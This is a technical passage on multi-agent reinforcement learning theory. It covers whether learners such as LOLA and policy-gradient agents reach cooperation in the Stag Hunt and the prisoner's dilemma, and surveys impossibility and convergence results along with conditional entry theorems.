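So far both agents have used the same learning rule. If the agents have different owners, each owner can choose a rule, and may do better with one that takes advantage of the other agent.

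In the Stag Hunt this conflict doesn't arise. With η = 0.05, replacing one of two policy-gradient agents with a LOLA agent enlarges the Stag basin from 12.5% to 20.7%, and replacing both enlarges it to 28.1%. Each agent gets a payoff of 4 in the Stag basin and 3 outside it, so with uniform starts, each owner does better on average by choosing LOLA, whatever the other chooses.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma leaves more room for exploitation. Foerster and colleagues paired agents that used different learning rules and recorded the reward per round. In second-order LOLA, an agent models its partner as a LOLA learner. The table gives the reward of the agent whose rule is in the first column.

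| Own rule | Partner uses policy gradient | Partner uses LOLA | Partner uses second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 | not reported |

Among these three rules, LOLA is the best reply to LOLA, so if both owners use it, neither would gain by switching to one of the others. But owners could choose from many more rules, and Foerster and colleagues leave open whether an adversary could exploit LOLA by searching more widely than gradient methods do.

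One danger for a LOLA agent is a partner that doesn't learn. If the partner always hunts Hare and the agent has η = 0.25, the agent's probability p of hunting Stag changes at rate 4p − 3. If p starts above 0.75, the agent ends up always hunting Stag, because its update assumes that the partner is learning, and it earns 0 instead of the 3 it would get from hunting Hare. With η = 0.05, the rate is 0.8p − 3, which is always negative, so this can't happen. A longer look-ahead therefore enlarges the cooperative basin between two LOLA agents, but makes each of them more vulnerable to a partner that has stopped learning.

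In the 2020 working draft *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, Clifton and Riché argue that owners should judge learning rules by a stricter standard, learning equilibrium, a term Brafman and Tennenholtz introduced in 2003. In the learning game, each owner submits a learning algorithm and receives the long-run average reward it earns. A learning equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so no owner can gain by submitting a different algorithm. Two algorithms that converge to a Nash equilibrium when they play each other may still not form a learning equilibrium, because one owner might have earned more by submitting an algorithm that led the other agent to learn different behavior.

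Clifton and Riché construct a learning equilibrium by combining a cooperative learner with a threat. The agents' owners first agree on a measure of welfare, such as the sum of the rewards. The agents then learn and act in blocks of time. If one agent sees that the other followed the agreed algorithm throughout the previous block, it spends the next block learning and then playing the policy that maximises welfare. If the other deviated, the first agent learns and plays a policy that limits the other's reward.

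The punishment lasts one block and stops if the deviation stops. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with Skyrms's payoffs, an agent that defects for a whole block gets at most 4 per round in that block and at most 2 per round in the next. If the second block is at least as long as the first, the agent's average over the two blocks is at most 3 per round, which it could have got by cooperating.

Their theorem states that these algorithms form a learning equilibrium and converge to a locally welfare-optimal policy. It assumes that

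- each agent can verify whether the other is following the agreed algorithm,
- punishment leaves an agent worse off than any locally optimal cooperative policy would,
- the agents learn both kinds of policy accurately and fast enough,
- the time spent learning becomes a negligible share of the total, and
- rewards are bounded, and the influence of the starting situation fades quickly under any policy.

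The third assumption covers much of what a proof of entry would have to show, and the word "locally" matters. In the Stag Hunt, the total reward is 8 at mutual Stag and 6 at mutual Hare, but it drops to 3 if only one hunter switches from Hare to Stag. Mutual Hare is therefore a local maximum of total reward, and two agents that both use policy gradient on the total end up there from 28.1% of starting points. The threat also has no effect on a Hare hunter, who gets 3 whatever its partner does.

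Clifton and Riché also built versions for agents that can't inspect each other's algorithms. Each agent uses a statistical test to decide whether its partner's actions fit the cooperative algorithm, and punishes the partner for one episode if they don't. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with noisy rewards, two such agents learned to cooperate. Against a policy-gradient learner, the test detected the defections and the threat of punishment protected the agent from exploitation, but both agents ended up defecting.

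## Why there is no general proof that learners reach cooperation

No theorem guarantees that agents with an ordinary learning rule will reach cooperation from every starting point in every game where cooperation can last. Several independent results rule out different versions of such a theorem. Each result rests on its own assumptions, so a guarantee may still be possible where those assumptions don't hold.

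### Defection has a neighbourhood too

In most of the games above, defection is also a strict equilibrium. The local theorems about retention apply to every strict equilibrium, so defection also has a neighbourhood that agents probably never leave. If agents that start there end at defection with probability at least 1 − η, they reach cooperation with probability at most η, and smaller steps make η as small as we like. So agents using the same rule do not reliably reach cooperation from every start, which is why no theorem can guarantee it.

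In Skyrms's Stag Hunt we can calculate how much this excludes. Under exact policy gradient, the drift condition at mutual Hare is

8pq − 3(p + q) < 0,

where p and q are again the probabilities of hunting Stag. It holds in a ball of radius 1.06 around mutual Hare, and the part of this ball inside the square covers 85.5% of the starts. The local theorem for Hare therefore proves that at most 14.5% of starts lead to Stag. The true figure is 12.5%.

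Making the agents more patient does not remove the problem in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. For a Q-learner whose partner always defects, defecting is worth P − S more than cooperating at every discount factor γ. This gap is 1 with Skyrms's payoffs, so learners that start close enough to Always Defect still converge to it.

A theorem can still show that learners reach cooperation from a certain share of starting points, or with a certain probability from a random one. It can also apply to a different learning rule, such as one with lasting noise. But a new rule helps only if it removes the neighbourhood around defection in which learners converge to defection. LOLA does not do this in Skyrms's Stag Hunt, where mutual Hare remains an attractor at any look-ahead.

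Even if cooperation were the only equilibrium, an entry proof would still have to show that the agents settle down at all.

### Rules that use only an agent's own payoffs

A policy-gradient agent needs to know its own payoffs and what the others are currently doing, but not what the others want. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call such rules uncoupled. They prove that no uncoupled rule leads to equilibrium in every game, even if we consider only games with a single equilibrium. The theorem covers rules that

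- are deterministic and run in continuous time,
- depend only on the players' current strategies and the agent's own payoff function,
- change smoothly with the current strategies, and
- are required to correct small deviations from the equilibrium at an exponential rate.

One of their two examples builds on a game by James Jordan. Three players each choose A or B. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. A player who matches the next player gets 0. Otherwise, the player gets 1 for choosing B or some number a for choosing A, and each player has its own a.

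In the only equilibrium, each player chooses A with probability a/(1 + a), where a is the previous player's number. This probability makes the previous player indifferent. If all three numbers are 1, everyone chooses A with probability 1/2. If the third player's number is 1.5 instead, the first player chooses A with probability 0.6, and the other two stay at 1/2.

Suppose that the players' probabilities of choosing A are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. This is the equilibrium in the game with 1.5, so a successful rule must keep the first player at 0.6 there. The first player's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule also keeps it at 0.6 in the original game, where the equilibrium is 0.5. The same holds for every player and every small error, so no player ever corrects its own error. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) calls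 the previous player's payoff a hidden parameter, because it determines a player's right strategy but that player does not know it.

The matrix of derivatives at the equilibrium has zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to zero. The convergence that Hart and Mas-Colell require would need every eigenvalue to have a negative real part, which is impossible when they sum to zero. Under policy gradient, the third player reacts to the first player's error, the second reacts to the third, and the error grows as it passes round the group.

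This result rules out any proof that learners reach cooperation that begins by showing that an uncoupled rule finds an equilibrium in every game, but it leaves open a proof for one game or one family of games. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that uncoupled rules converge in two-player zero-sum games, two-player potential games and some others. They suggest that the rules converge in the first two families because an agent's own payoffs carry information about the other agent's. In a zero-sum game, for example, one agent's gain is the other's loss.

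The theorem also does not cover rules that use the other agents' payoffs, such as LOLA and prosocial agents, whose updates depend on the partner's reward. Nor does it cover rules that give each agent extra internal variables besides its current strategy. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) proves that uncoupled rules with such variables can converge to mixed equilibria.

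Correlated equilibrium is a weaker goal than Nash equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, the agents act on signals that may be related, and none gains by ignoring its signal. Some uncoupled rules converge to the set of correlated equilibria in every game with finitely many actions. But in the Stag Hunt this set includes mutual Stag, mutual Hare, and a coin toss between the two, so agents can converge to this set without cooperating.

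### Random search with a short memory

In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) let players choose at random. Play now proceeds in rounds, and each player sees everyone's actions but knows only its own payoffs. If players remember only the last round, no uncoupled rule that stays the same over time can guarantee that play settles at a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. A two-player game with three actions, α, β and γ, shows why. If neither player chooses γ, the first player gets 1 when their choices match, the second gets 1 when they differ, and the other player gets nothing. If exactly one player chooses γ, that player gets nothing and the other gets 1. If both choose γ, each gets 1.

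The only pure equilibrium is (γ, γ), which is also the only outcome that gives both players 1. In each of the nine combinations of actions, at least one player is already playing a best reply. A rule that works in all games must make this player repeat its action, because the other player's payoffs could make the current combination the only pure equilibrium. So at most one player changes its action at a time.

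If neither player is playing γ, they cannot both switch to it in the same round. If exactly one is playing γ, the other is already playing a best reply and doesn't switch. So the players never reach the outcome that is best for both, where both play γ, unless they start there. Hart and Mas-Colell show that this problem doesn't arise in two-player games where best replies are always unique.

If players remember the last two rounds instead of one, there is a rule that makes play settle at a pure equilibrium with probability 1 from every start. Each player repeats its action if no player changed its action between the last two rounds and its own action was a best reply. Otherwise it picks an action at random. This works for any number of players, in every game that has a pure equilibrium.

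This is a global convergence theorem for uncoupled learners, but it does not guarantee cooperation. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters who have just made different choices are equally likely to end up at Stag and at Hare. If both have chosen Hare twice in a row, they never hunt Stag again. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the same rule always leads to mutual defection.

### Equilibria that form a loop

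Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) prove in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* that some games have no learning rule that ends exactly at the Nash equilibria, even if the rule can use everything about the game and not only an agent's own payoffs. The theorem covers every continuous, deterministic rule in which the current strategies determine what happens next.

What "ends" means here is important. Milionis and colleagues call a state chain recurrent if the agents can return to it with the help of occasional nudges, however small we require the nudges to be. By a theorem of Charles Conley, a system always moves towards its chain recurrent states in the long run. Milionis and colleagues require these states to be the Nash equilibria and nothing else. They show that this is impossible in the following game from Kohlberg and Mertens, where the row player's payoff comes first:

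| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **2** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **3** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine cells are equilibria, and they are the corners of a six-sided loop of equilibria. At (1, 1), for example, the column player can shift gradually to action 3 without lowering its payoff, which takes the pair to (1, 3). The row player can then shift to action 2, also without lowering its own, and so on around the loop.

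The proof uses the fact that the loop has a hole in the middle but the whole set of strategy pairs does not. If the rule drew every state steadily into the loop, it would in effect shrink a solid object onto a ring without tearing it, which is impossible.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that a very simple rule reaches an equilibrium from every start in every game. It picks one equilibrium and moves straight towards it. Milionis and colleagues, who include two of these three researchers, therefore overstate their earlier result when they informally describe it as a proof that in some games every rule has starting points that do not lead to an equilibrium.

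In the game above, the simple rule could move the players toward (1, 1) and stop at any other equilibrium on the way, so that every path ends at an equilibrium. But small nudges could carry the players round the loop to (2, 2) and then off the loop, and the rule would then take them back through the middle to (1, 1). The states in the middle are therefore chain recurrent, although they are not equilibria. The theorem rules out convergence that is robust in this strict sense, but not convergence itself.

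The loop also depends on coincidences in the payoffs. Milionis and colleagues prove that in games without such coincidences, the simple rule meets their requirement if its speed falls to zero at every equilibrium. They prove a broader negative result for approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating. No rule can make the approximate equilibria the only chain recurrent states for a set of games large enough that a randomly drawn game has a positive chance of belonging to it.

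The simple rule would solve the entry problem in the Stag Hunt if it moved agents towards mutual Stag without stopping at the other equilibria, because agents would then reach cooperation from every start. But they would ignore their rewards. Two agents that each hunt Stag with probability 0.5 would move towards Stag even though Hare gives a higher reward against such a partner. So continuous rules that reach cooperation exist, but it is difficult to find one that agents could follow by learning from experience.

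For large games, someone must also find the equilibrium before the rule can move play toward it, and no fast method for finding it is known. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that this is the real obstacle. They call a rule locally tractable if the computing time per step grows only polynomially with the size of the game, though the number of steps may be enormous.

No known locally tractable rule converges to an equilibrium in all games from all starting points. According to the conjecture, such a rule exists only if there is also a fast algorithm for finding Nash equilibria. Most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists. Biggar and colleagues prove the conjecture for the simple rule and give evidence that the general version will be hard to prove with the usual methods.

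### Questions of entry that no algorithm can answer

There is also no general method for settling the question case by case. *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2022) proves that for some games, no method can decide for every start whether the agents will enter a given region.

Their result concerns the replicator dynamics in a single population. They construct a payoff table under which these dynamics can simulate any computer program. The starting shares of the strategies encode the program and its input, and the population enters a particular region if and only if the program stops with a particular output. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. An algorithm that could decide, for all starting shares and all such regions, whether the population enters the region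 would also decide whether every program stops, so no such algorithm exists.

The game is very large. The proof guarantees only that about 10¹⁷ strategies are enough, although Andrade and colleagues think fewer would be. The proof also relies on continuous time. Multiplicative weights is a version of the replicator dynamics that proceeds in steps, and they prove that it can imitate programs only for a limited number of steps, because the difference between the two versions may grow with time. It is not known whether multiplicative weights can imitate every program.

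Undecidability means that no single algorithm is right about all starts and all regions in such a game. A particular case can still be answerable. In the Stag Hunt under the two-agent replicator dynamics, for example, the equation p³(1 − p) = q³(1 − q) is enough to find the answer for every start. Andrade and colleagues note that specific games and learning rules may well be decidable.

They also conclude that convergence to equilibrium is undecidable in general, because it is a special case of entering a region. But a special case of an undecidable problem can be decidable, so the theorem alone does not prove this. The regions in their proof encode a program's output, whereas we want to know about regions around a cooperative equilibrium.

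If a starting point leads to a strict equilibrium, a precise enough simulation will eventually show that the agents have entered its certified region. If they have not entered it yet, it is hard to know how long to keep simulating. This problem does not arise in the Stag Hunt, because agents eventually enter the certified region of either Stag or Hare unless they start exactly on the separatrix.

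### Cycles, chaos and boundaries that nobody can compute

Agents can fail to reach a cooperative equilibrium even when it is the game's only pure equilibrium. Suppose two players each choose Heads, Tails or Join. In the table, the row player's payoff again comes first.

| | Heads | Tails | Join |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 0 |
| **Tails** | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Join** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 3, 3 |

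If both players join, they are at a strict equilibrium and each gets 3. If neither joins, the row player wants the two choices to match and the column player wants them to differ, so each keeps switching between Heads and Tails in response to the other.

Under the replicator dynamics, the ratio of a player's probability of joining to the geometric mean of its other two probabilities grows at the relative rate 3y − 1, where y is the other player's probability of joining. If both players' ratios start below 1, both probabilities of joining are below 1/3, so both ratios fall and keep falling until joining has practically disappeared. The players then almost always cycle between Heads and Tails forever, with an average payoff of 1 each.

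For example, this happens if both players start with probabilities of 0.5 for Heads, 0.3 for Tails and 0.2 for Join. At least 22% of uniformly drawn starts meet the condition. So removing the defective equilibrium from a game does not guarantee that learners reach the cooperative one.

In continuous time, more complicated behaviour needs more than two dimensions. When two agents have two actions each, the state is a point in a square, and paths cannot cross. The Poincaré-Bendixson theorem then implies that the agents approach a resting point, a cycle, or a loop of resting points and the paths between them.

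In three or more dimensions, learning can be chaotic: tiny differences between starting points grow until the paths no longer resemble each other. Milionis and colleagues cite numerical studies that suggest chaos is typical. Andrade and colleagues show a game in which the replicator dynamics follow the Lorenz attractor, a well-known example of chaos, and the multiplicative weights algorithm follows much the same pattern over 10,000 steps.

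Even without chaos, separatrices are hard to find in games of realistic size. We could write down the separatrix of the Stag Hunt because a certain ratio stays constant along each path, but most games have no such constant quantity. Two agents with one round of memory already have too many probabilities between them to cover with a grid of starting points. Martucci and colleagues note that explicit calculations of basins are scarce for learners that distinguish several situations, and their own bounds are for agents that distinguish only two.

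However, a proof of entry does not require the whole separatrix. A short calculation can establish entry from one starting point. Take two policy-gradient agents in the Stag Hunt that start at 0.98 and 0.55, with exact gradients and a step size of 0.1:

| Step | First agent | Second agent | Distance from mutual Stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.980 | 0.550 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.642 | 0.372 |
| 2 | 0.857 | 0.702 | 0.331 |

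The certified region has a radius of 0.354, so the agents enter it at the second step, and the local theorem applies from then on. Each update depends continuously on the current state, so the same holds for all starting points close enough to this one. For larger games and longer runs, the calculation must also track rounding errors, which grow quickly when the dynamics are chaotic.

### Games in which learning always settles

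Global proofs of convergence do exist for games in which some quantity can only rise as the agents learn. A quantity that always moves in one direction along a path is called a Lyapunov function.

The simplest case is a game in which all agents receive the same reward V. Each agent's policy gradient then points in a direction that raises V for everyone. With very small steps and no limits on the parameters, V grows at a rate equal to the sum of the squares of all the derivatives:

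dV/dt = Σ (∂V/∂θ_i)².

The agents cannot cycle, because V would have to return to an earlier value. Since V also has an upper limit, the agents must approach states where every agent's gradient is zero.

Potential games extend this argument to agents with different rewards, because the potential Φ changes by exactly as much as an agent's own payoff when that agent changes its strategy alone. In Skyrms's Stag Hunt, it is

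Φ(p, q) = 4pq − 3(p + q).

Its derivative with respect to p is 4q − 3, which is the first agent's policy gradient. The potential therefore rises until the agents reach an equilibrium, which may be the worse one:

| State | Potential | Payoff to each hunter |
|---|---|---|
| Both hunt Hare | 0 | 3 |
| Both hunt Stag | −2 | 4 |
| Mixed equilibrium | −2.25 | 3 |

Mutual Stag and mutual Hare are both local maxima of the potential, and Hare is the higher one. This lets us prove that some agents will not cooperate under any learning rule that never lowers the potential, such as policy gradient or the replicator dynamics. The potential is −2 at mutual Stag, so agents that start with a higher potential cannot end up there. These starts make up 36% of the square and include every start in which both agents play Stag with probability below 1/2.

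Agents with identical rewards can also converge to the worse outcome. Suppose both get 4 if they both hunt Stag, 3 if they both hunt Hare, and 0 otherwise. Under policy gradient, the separatrix is p + q = 6/7, and the agents end up at Hare from 36.7% of starts. At mutual Hare, the shared reward would rise only if both agents switched, but each agent's gradient accounts only for its own switch.

Similar results hold for some games with several situations. Martucci and colleagues report that independent policy gradient converges at a polynomial rate in Markov potential games, which extend the idea of a potential to such games. But the repeated prisoner's dilemma is not a potential game in general. With Skyrms's payoffs and γ = 0.6, three strategies are enough to show this. Suppose two players both start by cooperating unconditionally:

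| Who switches | From | To | Own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player | unconditional cooperation | Always Defect | 7.5 → 10 |
| Second player | unconditional cooperation | Trigger | 2.5 → 4 |
| First player | Always Defect | unconditional cooperation | 7 → 7.5 |
| Second player | Trigger | unconditional cooperation | 7.5 → 7.5 |

After four switches the players are back where they started. A potential would have risen on the first three switches and stayed level on the last, which is impossible because it must return to its starting value. The last switch is the neutral drift that undermines cooperation in populations.

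Other proofs cover weakly acyclic games, in which every strategy profile can lead to an equilibrium through some sequence of best replies made by one agent at a time. Martucci and colleagues prove that their learning rule converges to an equilibrium in such games, but again without guaranteeing which one.

Biggar and colleagues consider learning rules that converge to equilibrium in every game and have a quantity of this kind, called a Lyapunov function. If the steps of such a rule and its Lyapunov function could both be computed quickly, two classes of computational problems that most experts believe are different would be the same.

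### Entry as a hypothesis

Many convergence theorems deal with these obstacles by assuming that the agents are at some point in a certain neighbourhood of the equilibrium. The simplest assumption is that they start there, as in the Q-learning theorem of Askenazi-Golan and colleagues. Another is that they can start anywhere but are in the neighbourhood by some later time T, as in the theorem of Shcherbinin and colleagues about corrections that fade.

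Such a conditional theorem is useful when we can establish its condition some other way. For example, a designer who controls both agents may be able to choose their initial policies. If both agents start out hunting Stag with probability 0.95, they are at a distance of 0.07 from mutual Stag. That is close enough even for the retention proof with noisy gradients, which covers starts within about 0.08.

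Experiments can also estimate the probability that agents reach the neighbourhood, which the theorem does not give. Suppose that agents are in the neighbourhood after 10,000 updates with probability 60% and that, by the theorem, agents in it at that time converge to cooperation with probability at least 95%. Then at least 57% of runs end in cooperation. The experiment only has to cover the first 10,000 updates, because the theorem covers all later ones.

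This works only if the experimenter can tell whether the agents are in the neighbourhood. Shcherbinin and colleagues suggest that an observable statistic, such as the rate of cooperation, could show when to switch off their correction. But the same rate can occur in different basins. In the Stag Hunt, a pair whose probabilities of hunting stag are 1 and 0.55 catches the stag in about 55% of rounds, and so does a pair whose probabilities are both 0.74. Under policy gradient, the first pair ends at Stag and the second at Hare.

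Even perfect cooperation in a repeated game may not mean that the players are at an equilibrium. Two unconditional cooperators are not at an equilibrium, but they behave just like two Grim Trigger players until somebody defects.

Readers make a mistaken prediction when they shorten "if the agents come close to cooperation, they will probably stay there" to "the agents will probably cooperate". One way to catch this mistake is to replace cooperation with defection in the theorem. If the theorem is still true, as it is for every result that covers all strict equilibria, it gives no reason to expect cooperation more than defection.

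The difference between reaching cooperation and keeping it matters for pricing software, because the theorem of Askenazi-Golan and colleagues covers only keeping high prices. The evidence on whether Q-learning sellers reach high prices comes largely from simulations. Martucci and colleagues report that Calvano and colleagues found collusive prices in such simulations in 2020, but that den Boer and colleagues argued in 2026 that the algorithms took implausibly long to reach them.
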